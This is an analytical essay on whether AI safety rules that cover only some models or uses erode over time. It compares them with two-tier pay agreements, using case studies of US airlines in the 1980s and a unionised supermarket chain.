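# Do AI Safety Rules That Cover Only Some Models or Uses Erode Over Time?

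## Partial rules and the ways they can change

AI safety rules are laws, regulations and company policies that require AI developers and users to test their systems, report on them or limit what the systems can do. Most of these rules have partial coverage, which means they bind some members of a group but not other, similar members. For example, a law may apply only to the largest models, exempt research, or cover only systems released after a certain date.

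How partial rules change over time is an open question. Lawmakers may extend a rule to everyone, the firms it binds may win exemptions, or the exempt part of the field may outgrow the rest. The main AI rules are only a few years old, so they provide little evidence. Labor contracts provide a longer record. Since at least the 1980s, many employers and unions have signed contracts that give newer workers worse terms than longer-serving colleagues for the same job. Some of those contracts lasted and others did not.

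### Thresholds, carve-outs and grandfathering

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that puts whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity under more scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Regulators could instead use the size of a developer's staff, a model's scores on tests of dangerous skills, or its number of users. All of these are rough proxies for risk, because most risks rise gradually while a threshold is a single step.

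A carve-out exempts a named kind of actor, model or use. For example, the AI Act does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*. Lawmakers can also combine the two devices. The Act exempts open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, from certain transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk.

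Grandfathering exempts things that existed before a rule took effect, either temporarily or permanently. The AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is used in listed sensitive areas or as a safety component of regulated products. Article 111 exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The drafters wanted to provide legal certainty, give operators time to adapt, and keep systems already in service in use, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

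There is also an economic case for grandfathering. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, argues that past compliance reduces the value of changing a rule, because people who obeyed the old rule must pay to adjust and society gains only the new rule's additional benefit. Sometimes that benefit is too small to justify the cost. If an AI system faced no comparable rule before, however, covering it gains the full benefit of the new rule, and the cost of adjustment is the only part of the argument that still supports an exemption.

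### How a two-tier labour agreement works

A two-tier agreement is grandfathering applied to pay. Martin and Heetderks (1990), in *Two-Tier Compensation Structures*, define tiers as the result of a change that adds lower pay levels for workers who start or change positions after a certain date, usually the day the contract takes effect. These workers do the same or equivalent work as their colleagues. Workers on the older, better terms form the high tier, and those on the newer, worse terms form the low tier. The tiers may differ in wages, in benefits such as holidays and health cover, or in both. In the surveys that Martin and Heetderks collected, the most common average wage gap was 20 to 29 percent of the high-tier rate.

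With a permanent tier, low-tier workers stay on a lower pay scale for as long as they remain, unless a later contract changes it. With a temporary tier, their pay reaches the higher scale after a set period. The Bureau of National Affairs, a publisher of labour-relations data, looked at 82 two-tier wage plans that employers and unions negotiated or modified in 1987. It classed 41 percent as temporary and 11 percent as permanent, and could not tell which type the rest were.

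The distinction is less firm in practice, because a merger date is a contract term that the parties can change. Northwest Airlines agreed in 1984 that the pay of newly hired flight attendants would catch up in five years. Before anyone had reached the five-year mark, management asked to extend the period to nine years. After a strike threat, the two sides settled on eight in 1988.

Unions accept lower pay tiers for future hires largely because those workers can't vote on the contract. Current members lose nothing on the day they ratify it, so union leaders can win approval for tiers more easily than for a pay cut that affects everyone. American law gives future workers little protection before they are hired. In *Gray v. Asbestos Workers* (1969), a federal appeals court held that a job applicant has no right to fair representation by the union.

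### Five outcomes in place of "erosion"

The "erosion" of a rule can mean several different events, some of which leave its text unchanged, so it is more useful to ask which of five outcomes has occurred.

Levelling up closes the gap by extending the stricter or more generous terms to those left out. Levelling down closes or narrows it by cutting, delaying or repealing those terms. The size of the gap alone doesn't show which has happened, and often both have. Martin and Heetderks describe a drugstore chain whose two tiers had almost converged after 16 years. Low-tier workers had received much larger raises than high-tier workers, which looks like levelling up. But management estimated that tiers had cut what the chain paid for an average hour of work by 8 to 10 percent. Classifying such a case requires knowing what each group would otherwise have received.

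Drift occurs when the text of a rule stays the same but changes in the world alter what it covers or achieves. The term "policy drift" comes from the political scientist Jacob Hacker. His paper *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) argues that American social programmes came to protect people against less because the risks people faced had changed and the programmes had not. Hacker was responding to colleagues who saw few formal cuts and concluded that the programmes were secure. The weakening was not always accidental, since opponents of a programme could let it weaken by blocking every attempt to update it.

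Hacker also argued that drift depends on how easily officials can bend a policy to new ends from within and how easily legislators can formally change it. Drift is most likely when both are hard. If officials have wide discretion but legislators are deadlocked, officials reinterpret the policy, which Hacker, following Kathleen Thelen, calls conversion. If legislators can add new policies but cannot bend or dismantle the old one, they build on top of it. If both kinds of change are easy, they revise it outright. A numerical threshold gives officials little to interpret, so on this reasoning it should drift whenever the legislature is deadlocked.

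Drift can widen a rule's reach as well as narrow it. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, treat American labour law and health care as contracting cases, and welfare and disability insurance as expanding ones. A fixed compute threshold could do both at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the training compute of frontier systems doubles about every six months, so more models cross such a threshold each year. But *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) warns that the threshold may also miss systems that do comparable harm with far less computation. The usual safeguard against drift is automatic updating, as when a law ties a benefit to inflation. For AI, the California report says regulators should be able to change the metric as well as the threshold's value.

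Drift is hard to document because it consists of things not done. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015), in *Reassessing Policy Drift*, note that the concept sets a high bar for empirical work. At a minimum, one must show that the rule's text stayed the same, that its coverage or effect measurably changed, and that something outside the rule caused the change. To show that the drift was deliberate, one must also show that someone tried to update the rule and someone else stopped the attempt.

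Sorting occurs when people, firms or activity move to where the rule does not apply. Hacker's leading example of drift involves a good deal of sorting. In 1974 Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, which included a little-noticed clause exempting health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Until then, most employers' plans had been run by independent insurers, which pooled medical risks across many firms. Corporations rushed to set up their own plans to escape state rules and share less risk with other firms. They then only had to keep Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily. KFF's *Employer Health Benefits Survey 2025 Annual Survey Summary of Findings* (2025) reports that 67 percent of covered workers were in self-funded plans in 2025, as were 80 percent of those at firms with 200 or more workers. Firms may have had other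 reasons to fund their own plans, so the clause may not explain all of that figure.

Unlike drift alone, sorting leaves a cluster of cases just below a threshold, or a surge in the exempt form soon after the rule begins. Sorting is harder to detect when firms decide for themselves whether a rule covers them. The California report cites an earlier AI rule in New York that left this judgement to firms, and says "null compliance" was widespread.

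The fifth outcome is persistence: the line, the gap and the coverage all stay roughly where they were. The list includes it because a partial rule may be stable, and because two years without change is weak evidence for any conclusion about a rule.

### When newcomers become the majority

Two-tier agreements contain a clock. Suppose that a fraction *a* of high-tier workers leaves each year, that the employer fills every vacancy with someone on the low tier, and that the workforce grows by a fraction *g* a year. Out of a starting workforce N, the high tier after *t* years numbers N(1 − a)^t, while the whole workforce numbers N(1 + g)^t. The low-tier share is therefore

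1 − ((1 − a)/(1 + g))^t

If 5 percent of high-tier workers leave each year and the workforce grows by 10 percent a year, low-tier workers become the majority in about 5 years. Without growth, it takes about 14. Expansion like American Airlines' after it negotiated tiers therefore makes low-tier workers the majority much sooner. A firm that shrinks as fast as its high-tier workers leave hires nobody, so it never develops a low tier.

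Turnover in American food retailing was commonly 30 or 40 percent a year. If high-tier workers had left at even 30 percent a year, low-tier workers would have become the majority in under two years, even if the workforce had not grown. It probably took longer, because recent hires accounted for much of the turnover. One chain, Giant Food, found that two-thirds of its new employees quit within three months.

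If the low tier is temporary, workers who stay long enough move out of it, which limits its share of the workforce. If pay merges after *m* years and everyone quits at the same rate, the low-tier share levels off at the value the formula gives for t = m. For a firm with 5 percent departures and no growth, that share is about 23 percent if pay merges after five years and about 34 percent if it merges after eight, the length Northwest settled on. With 10 percent growth, the share levels off slightly above half even if pay merges after five years.

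A low-tier majority matters because union members vote. Martin and Heetderks report that some union officials feared such a majority would vote out the leadership or even the union itself. Resentment also grows once low-tier workers have enough seniority that differences in skill or experience no longer explain the pay gap. But a majority doesn't guarantee levelling up. Balliet, a writer on labour relations whom Martin and Heetderks cite, expected that low-tier workers would be unlikely to strike against cuts to the high-tier rates in defence of people who had negotiated their inferior status.

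### Where labour tiers and AI rules part ways

The table sets the labour case beside the two most relevant kinds of AI rule.

| | Two-tier labour agreement | AI threshold or carve-out | Grandfathered AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the favourable terms | Workers hired before the date | Exempt developers, models or uses | Systems already on the market |
| Who loses by the line | Low-tier workers | People exposed to exempt systems; covered competitors | People exposed to older systems; makers of newer ones |
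| What a newcomer gets | The worse pay scale | Whichever side of the line it falls on | The stricter rule |
| How the favoured group shrinks | Workers quit or retire | Models outgrow the number, or lawmakers move it | Owners withdraw or redesign the systems |

The most important political difference between pay scales and safety rules is who has a grievance. Workers excluded from a better pay scale lose a benefit, but a developer exempt from a safety rule avoids a burden, so it has little reason to campaign for the rule to cover everyone. The firms with a grievance are those the rule binds. They can press lawmakers to extend the rule to their competitors or seek their own exemption, and the rule's structure doesn't determine which they will choose.

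Hacker, summarising the political scientist Paul Pierson, explains that welfare programmes last because cutting them imposes concentrated costs in return for diffuse gains. Extending an AI safety rule likewise imposes costs on a few identifiable developers, while the benefits are spread across members of the public, who each have a small and uncertain stake. Exemptions would then be hard to close for the same reason that pensions are hard to cut.

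The two cases are more alike at signing than this suggests, because future employees have no vote on the contract either. But those employees can vote once they join the union, while people harmed by an exempt model gain no comparable vote. Galvin and Hacker's work still offers them some hope. They argue that voters seldom force an update to a drifting policy, but organised groups sometimes do, and drift prompts new groups to form around the people it fails. Those groups would still have to defeat developers who know exactly what the exemption is worth to them.

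Grandfathering fits the labour model better. An older AI system resembles a high-tier worker, since both keep the old terms until they leave. The same formula then gives the share of systems under the new rule, with *a* as the rate at which owners retire or substantially redesign old systems. Passing half has no political meaning here, because AI systems, unlike workers, do not vote. Old systems are also less certain to leave than workers, who eventually retire. An owner can keep software in service for as long as it is useful, and has a reason to avoid any redesign that would end the exemption. If *a* falls to zero and the market grows by 10 percent a year, the exempt share still drops below half in a little over seven years, but the number of exempt systems does not fall.

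## US airlines: lower pay scales for new hires, 1983 to the early 1990s

Two-tier pay, with a lower scale for new hires, spread through the American airline industry in about three years and began to break down almost immediately. Airline workers called the older scale the A-scale and the lower one the B-scale. In 1983, American Airlines signed the contracts that its competitors copied. By the end of 1987, it had agreed to merge or drop the lower scales for its pilots, mechanics and flight attendants.

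### Deregulation and the first B-scales

Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, set air fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. According to *Deregulation and Labor Earnings in the Airline Industry* (Card, 1996), the board had admitted no new national carrier since 1938. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 removed most of these controls, and the number of certified airlines grew from 31 in 1977 to 93 in 1982. Many of the new airlines were nonunion. They also started during a recession, when surplus aircraft were cheap and laid-off pilots would accept low pay.

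In 1983, pilots' compensation averaged $111,000 at the established airlines and $36,200 at the new jet carriers, according to industry figures cited in *Eight Years of U.S. Airline Deregulation* (Spencer and Cassell, 1987). That September, Continental Airlines, one of the established carriers, filed for bankruptcy and cancelled its union contracts. It resumed flying three days later at about half the old pay.

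American Airlines put future hires on a lower pay scale, called a B-scale, and left current employees' pay unchanged. Charlier and Brown (1987), in *American Air Attendants Seek to Topple Two-Tier Pay*, quote its chief executive, Robert Crandall, calling this "the most humanistic approach" because it spared thousands of long-serving employees a large pay cut. The airline's ground workers accepted a B-scale first, and its pilots and flight attendants followed in November 1983 with agreements that made the two tiers permanent.

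Newly hired pilots at American would earn about half the going rate, according to *Flying the Line Volume II* (Hopkins, 2000), a history published by the Air Line Pilots Association. In return, the roughly 3,400 pilots already there got a small raise, a profit-sharing plan and a promise of no layoffs during the contract. American also promised to recall 500 laid-off pilots by 1986. Many other unions were accepting much worse. In *Economy improves; bargaining* (1984), the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.9 million private-sector workers under major settlements in the first nine months of 1983, and a fifth of them took wage cuts.

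A B-scale saves money only once the airline hires new employees. American calculated that its B-scale for pilots would cut wage costs by 40 percent if it lasted until every pilot it then employed had retired. Growth brought the savings sooner, because each additional employee started on the lower scale. According to Card's figures, American had 6,263 flight attendants at the end of 1980 and 10,292 at the end of 1987.

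The size of the pay gap depends on which attendants are compared. Charlier and Brown report that American's most junior attendants earned 37 percent less than they would have on the A-scale. They also cite an outside estimate that average pay in 1986 was $14,728 on the low tier and $33,530 on the high tier. That 56 percent difference overstates the effect of the two scales, because high-tier attendants had also worked there longer. But the gap between the scales did grow with seniority. Under the 1983 contract, a B-scale attendant in the 12th year would have earned less than half as much as an A-scale attendant with the same service.

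### Why profitable airlines went first

By March 1987 about two-thirds of US airlines had followed American in adopting lower pay scales for new hires. *Accounting for the Proliferation of Two-Tier Wage Settlements* (Walsh, 1988) found that in the settlements of 1983 to 1986, the more prosperous carriers were the first to negotiate such scales and the most likely to do so.

The timing of the savings helps explain this. An airline close to bankruptcy needs cash immediately, and it is probably not hiring. Eastern and Western, which were in serious trouble, cut the pay of existing staff and gave them 25 to 33 percent of the company's stock in exchange. A profitable airline that planned to expand could wait for the savings from a B-scale.

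Walsh accepts that cheaper rivals put pressure on the established airlines, but also lists other reasons for paying new hires less. Managers hoped to improve morale, strengthen their position in later bargaining and give their financial backers more confidence. They also saw a chance to change how many years a worker needed to reach top pay. Walsh therefore treats the tiers as part of a wider contest over labour relations in an industry that was consolidating again.

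Walsh also found that airlines often won lower pay scales for new hires despite considerable union opposition. Unions therefore do not always agree readily to such scales, even though future hires have no vote. Current members may object if they expect lower-paid colleagues to weaken the union or threaten their own jobs.

### How the scales merged

Many airlines had chosen temporary tiers from the start. Williams reports in *Earnings of employees in certificated air carriers*, using a June 1984 government survey, that airline tiers usually closed the pay gap over a set period, such as three or six years. American's permanent tiers were an extreme case, and United Airlines sought terms close to them.

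United was the country's largest airline and had just earned record pre-tax profits, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *United pilots appear ready to strike*. By April 1985 its pilots had accepted in principle a lower pay scale for new hires, but the union and the company disagreed over how long it should apply. United wanted new pilots to stay on it until they became captains, which could take 20 years. The union wanted the two scales to merge after five or six years.

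About 5,000 pilots went on strike on 17 May 1985. United had trained 570 new pilots without formally hiring them, and it counted on them to fly during a strike. All but a few refused. United could operate no more than about 15 percent of its flights, and within five days it had agreed to a five-year B-scale. The two sides would negotiate pay for later years, with binding arbitration if necessary, and any pilot who became a captain would move to the A-scale. The strike continued until 14 June because they had not agreed on the return to work, including what would happen to the 570 trainees.

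Those trainees would be paid on the lower scale. They had no vote on the contract, but United needed them to work during the strike, and by refusing they helped shorten the time they would spend on lower pay. According to *40th Anniversary United Airlines Pilots Strike* (Batkins, 2025), a union account, full parity took nearly five years.

American's pilots won better terms without a strike in 1985, in the middle of their contract, when the company was having trouble recruiting qualified pilots and keeping those it had just hired. The company raised B-scale pay in the early years by $300 to $700 a month and gave all pilots a 4 percent raise. It also agreed that after 17 years a B-scale captain would earn as much as a 12th-year A-scale captain, and promised to negotiate an earlier date. By 1986, according to Spencer and Cassell, no airline was negotiating new permanent tiers.

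The flight attendants took longer. When their contract came up for renewal in December 1986, the union asked for the pay scales to merge in the first year of service. American offered ten years, which the union said amounted to 15. In June 1987 the company imposed a contract that merged them in the 15th year, and the union then threatened a two-day strike just before Christmas. Brown (1987) reported in *American Air's Flight-Attendant Accord Will End 2-Tier Wage Carrier Pioneered* that three hours before the strike was due to begin, American agreed to a merger in the ninth year, while the union's president, Patt Gibbs, had been seeking five.

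| Date | Workers | When the low scale was to merge with the high one |
|---|---|---|
| November 1983 | American pilots | Never |
| November 1983 | American flight attendants | Never |
| October 1984 | United flight attendants | After 5 years |
| June 1985 | United pilots | 5 years on the low scale, with later years open to arbitration; immediately on promotion to captain |
| 1985 | American pilots | After 17 years, for captains |
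| July 1986 | Delta pilots | After 5 years |
| June 1987 | American flight attendants, imposed terms | In the 15th year |
| December 1987 | American flight attendants, agreed terms | In the 9th year |

Accounts conflict on when the lower pay scale for new flight attendants at Northwest merged with the regular scale. Spencer and Cassell describe a scale that merged after 16 years, whereas Martin and Heetderks report a five-year merger agreed in 1984.

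### A survey that found the low tier more satisfied

Accounts at the time often assumed that low-tier workers were resentful. Spencer and Cassell warned that American's permanent lower scale could lead pilots to feud in the cockpit. *Assessing Worker Attitudes under a Two-Tier Wage Plan* (Cappelli and Sherer, 1990) tested the assumption with a 1985 survey of employees at one airline that had introduced a temporary lower tier in 1984.

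They found that low-tier workers were significantly more satisfied than high-tier workers with their pay, their work and their supervision. Low-tier workers were also more optimistic about future pay, more confident that their jobs were secure, and more committed to both the company and the union.

Cappelli and Sherer attribute the result to differences in expectations. Low-tier workers knew about the reduced starting wage when they took the job, and people who found it unacceptable had presumably gone elsewhere. The two tiers also made different comparisons. A new attendant might compare the job with those of friends the same age, while a senior colleague might compare it with the industry before deregulation. On this account, a pay gap causes resentment only if lower-paid workers judge their pay against that of higher-paid workers.

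The survey can't show that this contentment lasted. The plan was a year old, so everyone on the low tier was a recent hire, which makes the effect of lower pay hard to separate from the effect of being new. These workers could also expect to reach the higher scale, unlike new hires under American's original contracts. Their views may have changed after several years of earning less than the people they worked with.

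A later replication at a unionised food retailer had different results from the airline survey. *Multi-tier wage structures in a unionized environment* (1993) repeated the core of that survey and of an earlier study with conflicting results. It tested the hypothesis that the top tier would be happier, and found evidence that the tiers differed in satisfaction with pay and in whether workers thought it fair. Workers who saw better chances of finding another job were also less satisfied and less committed to the company and the union. If the same was true of airlines, contentment on a B-scale would have depended partly on how many other airlines were hiring.

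### Three explanations against the dates

The dates rule out one explanation for the collapse of the pilots' tiers, that low-tier workers became a majority and voted the tiers out. When United's pilots went on strike, the airline had no pilot B-scale yet, so every striker was on the existing terms. At American, low-tier pilots could have outnumbered the original 3,400 only if the total had approached 6,800, or somewhat less if some of the original pilots had left. Card counts 6,344 pilots at the end of 1987, two years after the company first raised the B-scale. Delta also abandoned a two-tier plan in August 1988 for its nonunion workers, who had no contract to vote on.

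A low-tier majority is more plausible among American's flight attendants. If American had about as many attendants in late 1983 as in 1980, and 5 percent of the senior ones left each year, the formula for low-tier growth implies that newcomers made up half of the total by the end of 1987, when the union won its settlement. This estimate is rough, partly because American had acquired another airline, AirCal, whose staff may have joined on different terms. A low-tier majority did not have to replace the union's leaders before the union won its settlement. Gibbs, one of those leaders, was a 25-year veteran of the industry, according to a newspaper article reprinted by Corporate Campaign, the organisation of a consultant the union had hired.

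A tight labour market explains the pilots' case much better. Pilot hiring reached a record in 1985. New airlines were losing pilots to established ones, some carriers were lowering their hiring standards, and low pay made it harder to attract pilots from the military. American raised its B-scale before the contract required it, as one would expect of an employer that could not fill its vacancies.

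The same explanation does not fit the flight attendants. In March 1987 American was receiving 18 applications for every attendant job, yet it agreed to merge the scales nine months later. The threat of a strike during the Christmas rush is a more likely cause, although the company insisted that it could have kept flying with replacement staff. Competitors had also begun to merge their scales by then, so American would not have been alone in making the concession.

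The third explanation is that the low-wage competitors that had justified the tiers disappeared. Card attributes some of the later narrowing of pay differences within the industry to low-wage entrants going bankrupt or being sold, and to the surviving established airlines dropping their tiers. This does not show that the airlines dropped their tiers because the entrants disappeared, but the pressure on established airlines did ease at about the time this explanation would predict. The 11 original national carriers' share of traffic fell to 77 percent in 1984 and was back to 91 percent by 1988. By the end of 1986, 84 of 119 new entrants had merged, closed or otherwise stopped operating under their own certificates.

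The loss of rivals probably made it cheaper for established airlines to give up tiers, but it cannot have started the process. The United settlement and American's first raise for low-tier pilots came in 1985, when the number of certified airlines peaked at 106. People Express, the most prominent of the new low-fare airlines, was still independent then, and Continental, whose low costs American gave as a reason for keeping its tiers, was still waging fare wars in 1987.

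Continental and People Express, two of the surviving low-wage airlines, also had to raise pay because they could not keep their pilots. The pilot shortage therefore weakened two-tier pay both by raising the wage American had to offer and by narrowing the cost advantage of the airlines it was trying to match.

### What the merged scales paid

In the Christian Science Monitor's *Airlines closing door on two-tier pay*, American's spokesman said of the attendants' settlement that "the fact of a single scale is all right with us", as long as the airline could still hire at market rates. The article reported that starting wages were still well below those paid before two-tier pay began.

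At USAir, for example, flight attendants' contracts of the late 1970s and early 1980s raised pay by about 40 percent in the first five years of service and 14 percent in the next five, according to Card. In 1986 a new contract put newcomers on a scale 25 to 30 percent lower. The 1988 contract abolished that second tier but in effect kept its rates for people with little seniority. Pay now rose by only 17 percent in the first five years, then by 60 percent in the next five. USAir had replaced a pay difference based on hiring date with a much steeper scale for every newcomer. Walsh had listed this change in the length of the pay ladder among the attractions of tiers.

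The table uses Card's data to compare monthly pay across airlines, in dollars of the time, for a flight attendant with five years' service who flew 65 hours a month. The gaps are calculated from the 1987 figures.

| Airline | High tier, December 1987 | Low tier, December 1987 | Gap | January 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | $1,910 | $1,369 | 28% | $1,853 high, $1,328 low |
| Northwest | $1,840 | $1,248 | 32% | $1,311 |
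| TWA | $1,704 | $1,333 | 22% | $1,275 |
| USAir | $1,897 | $1,340 | 29% | $1,483 |
| United | $1,732 | $1,361 | 21% | $1,623 |

The four airlines with a single rate in 1995 all paid less than their own high tier had paid in 1987, even before adjusting for inflation. Prices had risen by about a third, so in real terms these airlines also paid less than their 1987 low tier. At American, the two scales still differed at five years' service, as expected if they merged in the ninth year. Attendants with five years' service in January 1995 had joined around 1990, so hardly any of them could have been earning the higher rate.

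These figures exaggerate the loss to a typical attendant. Flight attendants' average age rose by seven years between 1979 and the mid-1990s, and a steeper scale pays more to people who stay. Tiers also weren't the only reason pay fell. Card estimates that airline workers' earnings fell by about 10 percent relative to other workers' after deregulation. Airline managers and secretaries, few of whom belonged to unions, lost about as much as pilots and flight attendants.

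The airlines therefore levelled pay both up and down. Low-tier workers who stayed reached the higher scale years earlier than their first contracts had specified, including some whose contracts had made the lower tier permanent. Later recruits started on a single scale that was worse than their predecessors'. The same would happen to an AI safety rule if lawmakers extended it to every developer and relaxed its requirements in the same bill. Anyone who judged the rule only by how many developers it covered would see that as a success.

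### Tiers after the 1980s

Some of the tiers lasted longer than the headlines of 1987 suggested. The Christian Science Monitor reported that year that American had agreed to a single scale for its pilots, but in February 1991 those pilots were still bargaining over a two-tier scale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pilots Union Reaches Tentative Deal With American*. The tentative agreement changed the scale, but neither side disclosed how. The Los Angeles Times' *2-Tier Pay More Common Amid Mergers, Cost Cuts* reported that Northwest kept a lower scale for new pilots until a strike in 1998 won its gradual removal.

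Airlines could also get cheaper labour without adopting a B-scale. Spencer and Cassell describe how established carriers formed close partnerships with regional airlines in the 1980s. The regional airline took on the larger carrier's branding and fed passengers into its network, but paid its own staff less. Employees of the larger carrier feared that some of their work would go to these partners. Such a shift would be an example of sorting.

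The same fear caused a dispute at American after it bought a small carrier, Reno Air, in December 1998. Reno's pilots earned about half the $136,000 average for American's pilots. In February 1999 American's pilots demanded immediate raises for the Reno pilots and staged a ten-day sickout that disrupted travel for more than 500,000 people. They worried that American would shift flying to the cheaper group, so they had their own reason to close the gap. American agreed to raise the Reno pilots' pay, but more slowly than the union wanted.

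## US supermarkets: tiers that lasted

A supermarket chain in the Midwest kept separate pay scales while the airlines were merging theirs. Martin and Heetderks studied the chain under an invented name, Mayway. It adopted a lower scale for new hires in November 1978, five years before American Airlines, and its 1987 contract still had separate scales for most store jobs. By then low-tier workers far outnumbered high-tier workers. Both groups disliked the arrangement, but neither removed the union leaders who had negotiated it.

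### What Mayway and its union exchanged

Mayway sold clothes and household goods as well as food, and it was losing its protection from cheaper rivals. In its rural market, unionised stores' share of food sales fell from more than 60 percent in 1970 to about 30 percent in 1978. The union representing Mayway's workers had just joined the Retail Clerks, a national union, after a bitter campaign, and it wanted a strong first contract.

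The 1978 contract gave existing workers in most jobs a raise of 9 to 10 percent in the first year. In return, almost everyone hired later would be on a permanently lower pay scale, except skilled meat cutters and department heads. Mayway also agreed to recognise the union at new stores near its existing ones, and both sides understood that the company would keep building stores. Martin and Heetderks think the union probably would not have accepted tiers if the new stores had stayed outside the contract.

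The staff were divided by job type and hours as well as by hiring date. General merchandise clerks earned far less than food clerks, though their duties were often identical. Part-time workers earned less per week and had fewer benefits than full-time workers, and merchandise clerks hired after 1978 no longer got a higher hourly rate when they went full-time. Martin and Heetderks also treat workers at stores opened after 1978 as a low tier, because average pay there was lower. But that difference resulted from hiring dates, since any worker could transfer between old and new stores without changing pay scale.

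The table lists the top hourly rates for the high and low tiers at the end of each year, and the gap between them as a share of the high-tier rate.

| Job | 1978 | 1981 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashier, urban stores | $7.56, $7.46 (1%) | $9.16, $8.46 (8%) | $10.95, $10.25 (6%) |
| Cashier, rural stores | $7.56, $6.96 (8%) | $9.01, $7.71 (14%) | $10.15, $8.70 (14%) |
| Full-time merchandise clerk, urban stores | $4.79, $3.75 (22%) | $6.04, $4.50 (25%) | $7.04, $5.20 (26%) |

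Workers' pay depended more on their job than on their tier. In 1984, merging the two tiers would have raised the pay of a low-tier merchandise clerk at the top of the scale by $1.84 an hour. Becoming a low-tier cashier in an urban store would eventually have raised it by $5.05. An ambitious newcomer therefore had more to gain from a promotion than from campaigning against the tiers.

Mayway and the union added a benefit tier in April 1983, when new hires began to pay part of their health insurance premiums and to earn less for Sunday work. The tier lasted less than two years. The 1984 contract closed the gap mainly by worsening terms for longer-serving workers. It made everyone share the cost of insurance and phased out extra Sunday pay for the whole staff. In exchange, Mayway improved the health cover and offered it to 2,200 part-time workers who had none, which left them better off.

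### Savings and growth

Martin and Heetderks calculate that the wage tiers alone saved Mayway more than $27 million in 1987, or over 13 percent of its payroll for store staff. They compared the actual payroll with what the same people would have cost at high-tier rates. The figure leaves out any extra spending on recruitment and training. It also assumes that Mayway would have employed as many people at the higher rates, which Martin and Heetderks doubt because they credit the tiers with making much of its growth affordable.

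Mayway opened 16 stores under the tiers and added at least 6,000 workers. Between the mid-1970s and 1986, its unionised store staff grew from 6,000 to 16,000, while the combined staff of the state's other large unionised chains shrank from 23,500 to 16,000. Tiers can't explain all of this difference. Mayway also sold general merchandise, which its unionised rivals mostly did not, and about three-quarters of its workers were part-time, so its headcount overstates how much work it provided. But the union could tell its members that it was growing while many other unions were shrinking.

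### Who was unhappy, and how they voted

In March 1986, Martin and Heetderks sent questionnaires to the staff of 17 of the 39 stores under the contract. About 83 percent of the workers eligible for the study were on the low wage tier. Roughly a quarter of the recipients, 1,599 people, returned usable answers. They were slightly older and better paid than their colleagues.

Workers on both tiers were dissatisfied with the pay plan, on average. On a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, mean satisfaction was 3.2 on the high tier and 2.6 on the low tier. In the fuller version of the questionnaire, 79 percent of respondents thought the company had benefited substantially from the plan, and only 10 percent thought low-tier workers had. Forty-two percent agreed that the pay difference had caused tension between employees, and 31 percent disagreed.

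The two groups wanted different remedies. Among low-tier workers, 63 percent favoured raising their rates to the high-tier level even if high-tier workers got much smaller raises, and 39 percent of high-tier workers agreed. When asked about cutting high-tier rates to the low-tier level to help save their own store, 44 percent of low-tier workers and 12 percent of high-tier workers were in favour. This bears out part of Balliet's prediction that low-tier workers would do little to defend the higher rates.

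High-tier workers, whom the tiers were meant to protect, were more likely than low-tier workers to vote against the contract and against union officers. About 57 percent of high-tier voters said they had opposed the current contract, compared with 43 percent of low-tier voters, and 13 percent had voted against a sitting union officer, compared with 4 percent. That contract had frozen top pay rates and ended double pay on Sundays, which hurt senior workers most. Martin and Heetderks had instead expected low-tier workers to vote against contracts that kept tiers and against the officers who negotiated them.

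### Two conditions for a political problem

Martin and Heetderks conclude from earlier writing on tiers that few of the expected problems become a major political issue until low-tier workers either make up a relatively large share of those under the contract or gain enough seniority that differences in skill, knowledge and familiarity with the job disappear, leaving the hiring date as the only reason for the gap. They acknowledge that a tight labour market can cause recruitment problems sooner, as it did with American Airlines' pilots.

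By 1986, Mayway had clearly met the first condition, a low-tier majority. Its union responded by bargaining for smaller gaps between the tiers, but the tiers remained and the union's leaders kept their positions.

High turnover helps explain why, because it can meet the first condition while making the second harder to meet. If 35 percent of workers leave each year, a typical rate for food retailing, low-tier workers soon become a majority, but only 12 percent of recruits remain after five years. If 5 percent leave each year, a majority takes far longer to form, but 77 percent of recruits remain after five years. A supermarket with high turnover can therefore have a low-tier majority that consists mostly of recent hires.

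The calculation exaggerates the effect, because workers who get through the first months tend to stay, so a core of experienced low-tier workers still builds up. At Mayway that core was a minority. Of the 1,230 low-tier workers who answered the survey, 912 had not yet reached the top of their own pay scale, which took at least two years in any job and four in the three largest.

These newer workers also explain a result similar to the airline survey's. Low-tier workers at Mayway were more satisfied with their jobs than high-tier workers, and more committed to both the company and the union. But when Martin and Heetderks compared only workers at the top of their pay scales, the differences between the tiers were no longer significant. The more satisfied low-tier workers were mainly those still getting regular raises. Those who had reached the top of their scale had less favourable attitudes,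 much as the second condition would predict. But the survey didn't follow the same people over time, so it can't show that individuals' attitudes worsened as they stayed.

Expansion also gave low-tier workers fewer chances to compare their pay with that of high-tier workers. In the stores that Mayway opened after 1978, fewer than one respondent in ten was on the high tier, so newcomers seldom worked beside someone who earned more for the same job. Workers in those stores thought better of the company and the union than workers in the older stores did. New stores also created vacancies in better-paid jobs. Low-tier workers rated their chances of promotion at 3.6 out of 7, compared with 2.5 for high-tier workers.

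Of the workers, 71 percent accepted that the tier plan had led Mayway to open stores, but only 11 percent thought it had improved their own chances of promotion. Workers may have tolerated the tiers because the company was growing, which they would have welcomed with or without tiers. If so, workers at a chain that adopted tiers and stopped growing would have been less willing to accept them. Martin and Heetderks warn against applying their findings to companies that use tiers merely to survive.

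### A third tier

The union and the company also kept adjusting the terms. In 1981 they widened the gap in return for a clearer commitment to expansion, and members approved the contract by two to one. In 1984 they reduced the percentage gap for some jobs while freezing top rates, and only 53 percent voted in favour. In 1987 members rejected the first proposal by 5,147 votes to 3,316, mainly because about 60 percent of them would have had no raise for two years. A revised version brought most of the raises forward by a year and passed by 7,030 to 3,101.
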